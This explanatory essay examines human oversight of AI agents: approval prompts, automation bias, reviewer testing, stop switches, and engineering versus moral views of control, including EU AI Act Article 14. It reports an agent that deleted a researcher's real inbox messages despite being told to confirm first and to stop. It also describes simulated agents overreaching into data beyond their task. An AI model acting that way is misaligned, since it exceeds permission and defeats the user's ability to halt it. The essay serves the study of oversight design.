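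However, a user may reject a safe plan because it isn't what they wanted, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans people catch. Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee what the agent will do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. But a user who approves a plan to "remove old branches" can't tell from those words which branches the agent will consider old.

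### Reviewers who see the AI's opinion first

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Duolingo measured it in the staff who check its online English exam, which people use for college and visa applications. A model flags candidates whose typing suggests they are copying text, and a human proctor watches the recording and decides.

Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, attached fake alerts to 170 past sessions in which nobody had found cheating, and mixed these sessions into the proctors' normal work. The proctors rejected only half of the fake alerts. Ortmann Lee (2026) reports in *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* that they consistently scored above 90% on their regular accuracy checks.

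The original guidelines let proctors count "irregular typing patterns" as evidence, although typing had triggered the alert. Duolingo removed this item and told proctors to uphold an alert only if they saw suspicious behaviour in the video. In a second experiment with 170 other sessions, proctors rejected 71% of the fake alerts.

Proctors also rejected more real alerts (13%, up from 9%), but it is unclear whether they dismissed more correct ones. If 18% of real alerts were false and proctors never dismissed a correct one, better detection of false alerts would produce the same rise. If only 5% were false, proctors must have dismissed about 7% of correct alerts before the new guidelines and 10% after. The two experiments were also five months apart, so the guidelines may not explain the whole difference.

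Results differed widely between candidates, which the average does not show. Under the original guidelines, proctors rejected 68% of the fake alerts about Western candidates but only 18% of those about Chinese candidates. Under the new guidelines, they rejected 87% and 71% respectively. Each group had only 17 to 30 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a team that measures its reviewers' accuracy should also check whether their mistakes mainly affect one category of people.

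### How much depends on what people see

In other experiments, people caught far more than 13.6% of bad actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond the task, for example by reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

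People asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, spending about eight seconds on each decision. For a second group, a model let eight actions through and sent the other ten for human approval. Those ten included all seven cases of overreach, but this group blocked only 53.9% of the overreach.

A third group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they blocked only about 40% of the overreach. Yan added people to this group after the random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison.

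People may have done better here than in Anthropic's study because more than a third of the actions were overreach and the prompts described each action in plain language. Some approvals may also have been deliberate. For example, 88% of the people asked to approve every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested the effect of information directly. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

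| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

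Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. People would probably do worse in real use, where unsafe requests are much rarer.

More effort doesn't help if reviewers run the wrong checks. The 36 people in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

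Some combinations of people and AI do improve results. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked default judgments, which courts issue against people who don't answer a lawsuit. An AI assistant that cited the relevant documents raised the reviewers' accuracy by 6.0% and cut their time by over 25%. AI assistance also made pathologists more accurate in a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's answer in only 0.6% of observations, but the model was wrong in just 2.3%, so they had few mistakes to adopt.

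In both studies, the reviewers were making a judgement that was already part of their job, with the case in front of them, whereas an approval prompt interrupts someone who is trying to do something else.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). In factories and aircraft, designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable. The operators are left with whatever the designers couldn't automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

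People are badly suited to monitoring an automated system and to taking over when it fails. After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't keep paying attention to a display on which little happens. Operators need more skill than in normal operation when they take over, because something unusual is wrong, but their skills fade without practice. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, a person can't reliably check those decisions. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

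The shop could run into this as its assistant improves. Staff would handle fewer refund cases and gradually forget the policy's exceptions, while the cases that still reached them would be the hardest. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Refund staff could similarly handle some ordinary cases from start to finish.

The comparison has limits. Bainbridge's operators had too little to do, while Claude Code users answer dozens of prompts. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, argues that engineers too often treat variation in human performance as a defect, even though systems depend on people's ability to adapt.

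### What is the person there to do?

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that lawmakers often require a person in an automated process without deciding what the person is for. They list nine possible roles, including correcting errors, taking over in an emergency, explaining decisions, slowing the system down and taking the blame. Some of the nine roles serve moral rather than practical purposes.

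Nobody can test whether the person is succeeding until their role is defined. The role also determines what the person needs. Somebody who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while somebody who explains decisions only needs to understand them. If the shop wants its reviewers to correct wrongful refund promises, it has to give them the order record, the current returns policy, enough time and the authority to reject those promises.

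One of Crootof and colleagues' examples is a system that Michigan used to accuse people of unemployment fraud. An audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong when no person reviewed them, and 44% when somebody did. Human review seems to have helped a great deal, although the reviewed cases may have differed in other ways. Even with review, the error rate was terrible. The researchers therefore want regulators to set rules for the whole system, including the software, the display and the training, instead of just adding a person to it.

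### Testing reviewers with planted cases

A team can test its reviewers as Duolingo did, by mixing cases with known answers into their normal work. The shop could write realistic conversations that contain a wrongful promise, have a second person confirm the answer, and add one a day to the review queue. These cases must look like real ones and never reach a customer.

After two months, the shop would have about 60 results. If staff caught 45, their catch rate would be 75%, with a 95% interval of about 63% to 84%. That interval is narrow enough to rule out that staff are simply approving out of habit, but too wide to compare individual reviewers.

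The shop should plant acceptable conversations too, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every wrongful promise. It can place some cases at the start of a shift and some at the end to see whether reviewers' attention falls. If reviewers see the grader's verdict first, the shop also needs cases where that verdict is wrong, because they can agree with a correct verdict without judging the conversation themselves.

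Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The shop can reduce this risk by planting only a few errors and telling staff that it plants them. A more basic limit is that planted errors don't measure how well people detect the kinds of error nobody thought to plant, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out.

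### How many reviewers does a team need?

The basic calculation is

reviewers = cases per day × minutes per case / minutes of review per person per day

Suppose a company's agents take 5,000 potentially harmful actions a day, and each reviewer can concentrate for a total of five hours a day. The first two rows use the median times that Hossain and colleagues measured for the shortest display and the display organised around consequences. In the last row, an automatic filter flags 4% of actions.

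| What people review | Cases a day | Time per case | Hours a day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, short description | 5,000 | 16.3 s | 22.6 | 5 |
| Every action, organised evidence | 5,000 | 33.2 s | 46.1 | 10 |
| Every action, in depth | 5,000 | 5 min | 416.7 | 84 |
| Flagged actions only, in depth | 200 | 5 min | 16.7 | 4 |

The company would therefore need fewer people to study 200 flagged actions for five minutes each than to glance at all 5,000. It would also need some time to sample the unflagged ones.

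Four reviewers can handle 240 cases a day. This is enough for ordinary variation around 200 cases a day, but if a faulty release doubles the number to 400, 160 will be left over on the first day. The company should decide beforehand whether unreviewed actions stay blocked. If they go ahead after a time limit, the safeguard will fail when the company most needs it.

How long a reviewer should spend on each case depends on how serious a mistake would be. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which checking all nine figures in a financial brief takes 27 minutes, and an error that gets through takes up ten hours. Checking every figure therefore saves time if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error (27 minutes out of 600). In a test with AI reviewers, checking one figure caught 32% of the planted errors, checking three caught 48%, and checking all nine caught all of them. Human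 reviewers may perform differently, but one who has time to check only one figure in nine will miss most errors, however careful they are.

### Stopping a running system

Instructions don't reliably stop an agent. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. A stop control has to work outside the model, for example by cutting off the agent's access to the mailbox.

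LeadDev recommends that the engineer on duty be able to switch off a single capability at any hour, without help and without releasing new code. The team should also rehearse this, because otherwise it doesn't know whether the switch works.

Experienced users of Claude Code seem to rely more on interrupting the agent than on approving each step. In Anthropic's usage data, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users interrupt in 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%, but experienced users also approve more actions automatically. The figures don't show whether the interruptions came in time to prevent harm.

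Some failures happen too fast for anyone to interrupt. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) recalls Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who correctly judged in 1983 that a warning of a nuclear attack was a false alarm. Petrov had 30 minutes to decide, while many automated systems act within milliseconds. Bainbridge advised shutting a process down automatically where this is simple and cheap. If a process can fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't build one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process.

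### Which design suits which task?

For routine actions that a team can undo, such as edits to a saved copy of a project, the evidence favours automatic checks on every action and human review of a sample afterwards. The sample should include cases the checks passed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for a US food-aid programme. Reviewing only the AI's flags brought 17 to 21 jurisdictions within the target error rate, depending on how many errors the AI detected. Adding ordinary review of other cases raised that to 25 to 27.

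An action that should never happen needs an automatic block, because a person asked to review it could still approve it, as in Yan's second group. People are more useful when the automatic check is unsure. Hossain and colleagues suggest having the check block clear violations and send a reviewer the cases where it lacks evidence, with a note of what is missing.

Having the user approve a plan suits long tasks with real choices, such as how to reorganise a database, because the user can correct a wrong assumption before the agent builds on it. The team still needs an automatic check that the agent's actions stay within the plan.

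When a decision seriously affects somebody, as in an exam, a diagnosis or a court case, it is better to have a trained reviewer who can see the original evidence. Duolingo's experience suggests that the reviewer should have to find support from outside the AI for its conclusion.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its study doesn't contradict this, because examining one database change with time to think is very different from answering the fiftieth prompt of a session. But the study doesn't show that such reviews work either, so the argument for them rests mainly on how much harm a mistake could do. A team that follows the advice should keep these reviews rare and show the reviewer exactly what will change. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that prompts also show whether the user can undo the action. The team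 can test the reviews by planting a faulty change in a rehearsal and seeing whether the reviewer stops it.

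## Is human control an engineering constraint or a moral position?

If the only reason to have a person approve an AI system's actions is to catch mistakes, a team should drop the approver as soon as something else catches more of them. Many people think some decisions belong to people, however low the error rate of the alternative. A team doesn't have to choose between these views while its human approver is also its best check. The tests of human reviewers suggest that the approver is often no longer the best check, at least for quick decisions about single actions.

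### Control as a requirement

On the engineering view, human control is a requirement, like the load a footbridge must carry. A client or a building code sets the load, and the engineer has to show that the bridge will bear it, in whatever material works. Similarly, somebody specifies what the system must never do, how fast it has to stop and how often it may fail. The team then meets the specification with people, software, physical barriers or a mixture.

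The University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), by the safety engineer John McDermid, describes two ways people can control a system: overriding it while it runs, or deciding beforehand whether to let it run at all. An override is useful only if the person has time to understand what the system is about to do, the knowledge to judge it and the skill to step in. That knowledge should come from outside the system. A judge who gets a recommended sentence from a program can compare it with case law, but somebody who knows only what the program displays may end up clicking "OK" every time.

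If nobody can meet those conditions, the engineer builds the intervention into the system. For example, computerised stock markets automatically suspend trading in a share when its price leaves a set range. McDermid calls this an automated off switch. Other systems can't safely stop at once. A driverless car has to keep driving, perhaps for tens of seconds, until it reaches a "minimum risk state", such as being stopped at the side of the road. A ship might need several days to reach port.

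| Form of control | Example at the shop | What the team has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Human override | Staff can cancel a refund promise before the customer sees it | Staff have the time, independent knowledge and skill to judge it |
| Automated off switch | Refund promises stop when the copy of the returns policy is a day old | The switch detects the problem in time, and stopping is safe |
| Minimum risk state | The assistant passes every open conversation to staff, then shuts down | The assistant works safely until the handover is complete, even with a fault |

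People have less direct control in each row than in the one above, so the team needs stronger evidence about the system itself.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, separate control from oversight, which laws and standards often confuse. In their terms, control operates before or during use and prevents failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or through management and policy, and detects failures, repairs the damage or gives people an incentive to prevent the next one. A cap on refund size is control, while reading 200 finished conversations a week is oversight. An alert can help prevent harm only if a person or a program can act on it in time.

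They also want developers to argue in writing that their methods are sufficient. For each method, the developer would record the risk it addresses, what people do, which conditions it depends on, how it can fail and when somebody will review it. Saying there is a human in the loop isn't enough, because the person may be a "veneer" on an automatic process. Writing down the conditions also helps a team notice when a control has stopped working. A self-driving car might rely on a passenger who can take over in heavy rain. If the operator starts using the same car to transport children, it loses that control because they can't take over.

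The main advantage of treating human control as an engineering constraint is that an outsider can audit it. People who disagree about ethics can still agree on whether a system stopped within two seconds, or whether staff caught 45 of 60 planted errors.

### Control as something owed to people

*Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Technical Detail. It's an Ethical Position*, an essay from Queen's University in Canada, argues that humans should stay involved even after AI systems improve. It draws on interviews with two of the university's researchers. One of its examples is the committees that decide whether trainee doctors can progress, which increasingly use language models to summarise the trainees' evaluations. This raises the question of who is responsible if a model's recommendation unfairly holds a trainee back. A trainee can ask a biased examiner to explain a judgement and can dispute the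 explanation, but a model's score is harder to challenge because it looks like the neutral result of a procedure. Benjamin Kwan, who studies these tools, wants AI to be "another voice at the table" and never the final authority.

Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a system causes harm and nobody can properly be held morally responsible. The idea of meaningful human control, which campaigners first used in debates about autonomous weapons, is meant to close such gaps. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions, which Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, explain:

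- **Tracking:** the system, including the people in it, responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or interacts with the system has a proper technical and moral understanding of what it can do and what effects it may have.

A thermometer tracks temperature because its mercury responds to changes in temperature and not to changes in humidity. Suppose the shop's assistant refuses a late return from a customer who has been in hospital. If staff would consider the hospital stay a good reason for an exception, and the assistant can neither make one nor pass on the request, the system fails the tracking condition because it responds to the return date instead of the relevant reasons. If nobody at the shop understands this limitation, the system also fails the tracing condition.

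The moral view also includes a claim to self-government, which the heads of two AI companies discussed publicly in November 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI said people should have "agency over the future". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that Altman also called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea". On 25 November, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity should eventually hand authority to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that he did not want people to surrender their free will, and that no gain in efficiency or security was worth the loss of legitimacy or self-determination.

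Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy. He argued that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. This is a strong argument for the moral view, because many people support elections for reasons other than voters' accuracy. Proof that experts make fewer mistakes than voters wouldn't change their minds.

However, Amodei does not apply the argument to every decision. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) describes how he separates governing people from completing tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. For such tasks, he thinks more AI autonomy is clearly desirable in many cases. In February he had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He has also said that people should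 stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply in November did not address his earlier remarks.

The remarks are consistent if all life-critical decisions are tasks, like braking a car. But choosing which patient gets the last bed in intensive care is both life-critical and an exercise of power over people, and the distinction between governing and tasks doesn't determine who should make that choice.

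Both executives have a commercial interest in how the public sees AI. Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". The two companies have made similar choices in coding agents, at least, where both now offer an automatic reviewer in place of a person who approves each action.

### When the automatic check makes fewer mistakes

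To see where the two views differ in practice, suppose the shop's assistant also looks for customers who claim refunds dishonestly, and proposes to close their accounts. It proposes 1,000 closures a year, of which 900 are justified and 100 would hit honest customers. At present, an employee approves or refuses each one. The shop then tests an automatic check on the same proposals:

| Who has to agree to a closure | Honest customers' accounts closed | Dishonest customers' accounts left open |
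|---|---|---|
| Employee only | 60 | 45 |
| Automatic check only | 20 | 45 |
| Both | 15 | 85 |

On the engineering view, the check should replace the employee unless the benefit of using both outweighs the drawbacks. Compared with the check alone, using both protects five more honest customers a year but leaves 40 more dishonest accounts open. The employee would also have to review the 875 proposals that the check passes, about 73 hours of work at five minutes each. Wages aside, keeping the employee is worthwhile only if closing an honest customer's account is more than eight times as bad as leaving a dishonest one open, which is the same kind of comparison that sets an alert threshold.

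New evidence could reverse this answer. The check might miss a new kind of fraud, or its 20 mistakes might nearly all affect customers from one country. The employee might do much better with the full order history and more time. The shop can test all of this, and should give the employee the job back if the results support doing so.

On the moral view, a lower error rate, such as 10 mistakes by the check instead of 20, wouldn't remove the need for human control, because closing an account for fraud means accusing the customer of dishonesty. A person at the shop should be able to say "I decided this, and here is why", and should have to listen to the customer's answer.

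But this view would be hard to defend if it meant keeping the employee instead of the check. The shop would then close 40 more honest customers' accounts a year, and those customers could reasonably say they would have preferred accuracy. Using both avoids the problem. The moral objection is to a machine deciding to act against someone, so it hardly applies to an automatic check that can only refuse a closure. The employee still makes the final decision to close an account, and fewer honest customers lose their accounts than under either method alone. In this example, keeping human judgement means more fraud and more spending on wages.

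Requiring human judgement can do much more harm in other settings. If a person had to approve each time a driverless car braked, the delay would kill people. Anyone who holds the moral view has to say how much extra harm they would accept to keep human judgement, and few would accept an unlimited amount. Most people, then, probably give the claim to human judgement large but limited weight.

Other facts could change the moral answer more than the error rate does. Customers would have less reason to complain if they had chosen a fast automatic decision over a slower human one, if a closure lasted only a day, or if an employee with the power to reverse it heard every appeal. It also matters whether people can go elsewhere, as a shop's customers can but an asylum applicant can't, because no other government has authority over the case.

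### The values inside the numbers

The engineering calculation treats a wrongful closure as eight times as bad as leaving a dishonest account open, and engineers can't decide from engineering alone whether eight is too high or too low. The shop loses money when it leaves a dishonest account open, while an honest customer bears most of the harm of a wrongful closure. Two correct calculations can therefore lead to opposite decisions. If the shop counts only its own losses, it may treat the two mistakes as equally bad and remove the employee, whereas honest customers might set the ratio at 50 and keep the employee.

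Choices that look purely technical can also involve value judgements. Ali Etemad, an engineer interviewed in the Queen's University essay, found that different training algorithms can make a model more or less biased even when the data and the model stay the same. He also describes a trade-off between fairness and performance. A developer can make a model treat groups equally by making it worse for the group it serves best, but hardly anyone wants that. Deciding how much fairness is enough therefore requires a value judgement.

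A defender of the engineering view can reply that bridge engineers don't choose the load either. The University of York account requires confidence that a system is ethical and legal as well as safe, so somebody has to supply the ethical requirements. Writing a cost ratio down also makes it easier to challenge. A human approver applies a ratio too, but nobody can inspect it, and it may vary from one day to the next.

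This is a good reply as long as the people who bear the costs can see the ratio and have some way to change it. A figure in the shop's internal spreadsheet doesn't meet that condition. A customer might also object to losing an account without a hearing, even if the accusation is true. A cost ratio doesn't capture that objection well, because the calculation counts the closure as a success.

Another objection is that AI agents aren't much like bridges. Engineers can calculate what load a steel beam will bear. Manheim and Homewood note that control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system within limits, assumes a known system and enough feedback. A fuel injector meets those assumptions, so it needs no human supervision as it runs. If the setting changes or there is no limit on what the system can do, engineers can't design controls that reliably prevent failures. An engineer reasoning consistently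 would narrow what the agent may do until somebody can specify its limits, and would not deploy it if that is impossible.

### The person who takes the blame

The moral view has its own problem, because a company can appear to satisfy it with an approver who has no real power. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can blame an operator who had little control over an automated system. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

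One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident, but had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with it. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators did make serious mistakes, but the designers and managers had created the conditions for them.

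Elish sees the same risk for people who supervise self-driving cars. In 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver's job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency. When Elish wrote, it was the driver who might face criminal charges.

The shop could easily do something similar by giving an employee 200 proposed closures a day, a one-line summary of each and a target for clearing the queue. If a newspaper then found an honest customer whose account had been closed, the shop could name the employee who approved the closure.

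People who hold the moral view don't have to defend this arrangement. The Queen's University essay itself warns about symbolic oversight, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. By that standard, most of the responsibility for the closure belongs to whoever designed the employee's job. But the standard also means the shop has to find out whether its approver has enough time, information and authority, which are largely the things an engineer would check.

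Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, show how much the word "approver" can hide. They borrow a model from computability theory, in which a program can pause to consult an outside source of answers, called an oracle. Here the oracle is a person, and what matters is whether the answers can change the result. They describe three arrangements, using the example of a route planner:

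| Arrangement | What the driver does | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Accepts or rejects the one route on offer | Can only stop it |
| Endpoint action | Chooses among several finished routes | Makes the last step |
| Involved interaction | Answers questions about stops, timing and preferences as the program plans | Shapes it throughout |

An employee who can only accept or refuse a closure is in the first row. This can still be an important safety role, but the employee can't suggest a warning letter instead or ask the assistant to look at the courier's records.

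Giving the employee a larger part makes decisions easier to explain, because the questions a program asks along the way reveal something about how it reaches its result. But it also makes responsibility harder to assign. If an employee and the assistant exchange a dozen messages before closing an account, it may be impossible to say whose judgement was decisive. Chiodo and colleagues argue that this trade-off is unavoidable. If they are right, human control can't fully meet the moral view's requirements, which include both decisions that people can explain and a person who clearly answers for them.

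### Controlling a system by setting its limits

Both views so far treat removing the approver as a loss of direct human control. Nathan Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, argues that a person can have meaningful control over a system that nobody watches or can stop once it is running. Somebody who sets a thermostat to 72°F controls the room's temperature, even though the thermostat makes every adjustment, because the thermostat extends that person's will.

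Wood's main example is an autonomous weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander who understands this can limit where and when it operates, for instance by keeping it away from farmland and building sites. The commander can also choose which sensors must agree before it fires. Wood distinguishes the "policy loop", where people set the rules, from the "firing loop", where the machine carries them out. In his view, control requires a person in the first loop but not necessarily in the second.

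Wood contrasts this with systems to which people offload their will. Software that recommends targets leaves the final decision to an officer, who may defer to the software. He argues that an officer who does so has no meaningful control, even though no strike happens without human approval.

In the shop, an employee who clicks "approve" on whatever the assistant proposes has handed the decision to the assistant. A manager might instead write a rule that lets the assistant close an account only after three refund claims for goods that the courier photographed at the customer's door. If ordinary code enforces the rule, each closure carries out the manager's decision, even though the manager never sees the individual case.

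Wood also criticises the tracking condition. Suppose a colleague whose illness makes cold rooms dangerous comes to visit, and the owner forgets to turn up the thermostat. The thermostat doesn't respond to this moral reason for heating the room, but Wood thinks the owner still controls it and has been careless. Defenders of the condition could answer that it applies to the people and the machine together, and that the owner is the part that failed. The two sides would then disagree less about what went wrong than about whether to call it a loss of control.

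The argument has limits, some of which Wood states. It assumes that the people who deploy a system act in good faith and understand it well enough to predict roughly what it will do. It excludes systems that keep learning in the field. Wood also says that showing a weapon can be under control is not an argument for using it.

It is particularly hard to foresee what a language model will do. Wood compares unpredictable systems to a grenade, whose fragments scatter at random even though the thrower controls where and when to use it. But the fragments fall within a roughly known distance, while a model told to "close accounts that look fraudulent" could interpret the phrase in ways the manager never imagined. The comparison works much better if fixed rules limit what the model can do and the team has measured how often it makes mistakes within those limits.

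Wood's account also leaves out the person affected by a closure. Even if the manager fully controls the closures, an honest customer still wants somebody to listen.

### Dividing the question

A natural way to combine the views is to decide on moral grounds which decisions people must own, and on engineering grounds how they do so. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues come close to this. They use tracking and tracing to derive four properties that designers can work towards. The first adapts the operational design domain, the set of road and weather conditions in which an automated car may drive itself. They add moral conditions, requiring designers to state which morally difficult situations the system may handle. The shop might place suspected fraud and bereavement outside its assistant's domain.

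The other properties are that people and AI agents have compatible pictures of the situation, that responsibility matches ability and authority, and that the AI's actions link explicitly to people who know they are responsible. In the shop, a log that names the author of each rule could provide that link.

The division of labour might look like this:

| Decision | Who owns it | How the shop makes that real |
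|---|---|---|
| Promising an ordinary refund | The manager who sets the refund rules | Automatic checks on every promise, and human review of a sample |
| Closing an account for fraud | A named employee who can refuse, and who gives reasons | An automatic check first, then the employee, who studies the order records before seeing the model's opinion |
| Setting the acceptable rate of wrongful closures | A senior manager | A published limit, regular measurement and a way for customers to object |

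This distinction resolves much of the argument. People who care mainly about outcomes can accept the first row, and the second gives those who care mainly about accountability a real person to hold responsible. The same distinction explains why evidence that people approve shell commands carelessly has little bearing on who should decide a fraud case.

Amodei and Altman both say that people should stay in charge of society's future, and Castro suggests that AI executives may be less divided than they sound. But handing models thousands of separate tasks can amount to letting them govern. If models decide who gets a job interview, a loan or a place to live, people may lose much of their self-determination without anyone voting to give it up. The combined position still needs a list of decisions that people must remain responsible for, and people with different values will write different lists.

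They will also disagree about what owning a decision involves. Wood's argument implies that a manager who sets good rules owns all the closures that follow from them, while the Queen's essay implies that somebody has to judge each customer's case individually. Measuring error rates cannot settle this, because the two sides could agree on every rate and still disagree about ownership.

Good engineering doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer for a decision. Manheim and Homewood treat accountability as a separate requirement, which oversight can support but not ensure. A shop with excellent checks could close a customer's account and still refuse to say who made the decision.

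### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems and mixes the engineering and moral views of it. The shop's assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but software that screens job applicants does. The main duties for such uses start in December 2027.

Much of *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's page, reads like an engineering specification. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks, in proportion to those risks and to the system's autonomy. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, spot faults, interpret and override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that halts it "in a safe state". They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias.

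Other parts make more sense on the moral view. The risks include those to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. "Natural persons" (human beings) must be able to oversee the system effectively, so a provider can't meet the requirement with an automatic check alone, however accurate.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe an AI system that scores job applicants on their video interviews. The employer sets a pass mark, and neither the employer nor the applicants get an explanation of the scores. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system would need to be able to interpret a score and disregard it. But the article doesn't require a person to confirm each rejection, and it doesn't specify what share of bad rejections the overseers should catch. Chiodo and colleagues criticise the article for oversimplifying human involvement, since a person who can only stop a process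 affects safety very differently from one who shapes its result.

The article requires human confirmation of individual cases only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. An engineer could justify this as redundancy. If each person wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1%. If both tend to trust the machine, the figure could be close to 10%. But an engineer would accept a better automatic check in place of the second person, which the article does not allow. The requirement that both be human fits the moral view better, because it ensures that people take responsibility before anybody acts against the person identified.

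However, the two-person rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. On the moral view, these are some of the cases where the rule matters most, because a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of protection, and the person can't choose to deal with a different authority. An engineer would want evidence that the second person adds little in these settings, but the article doesn't require any.
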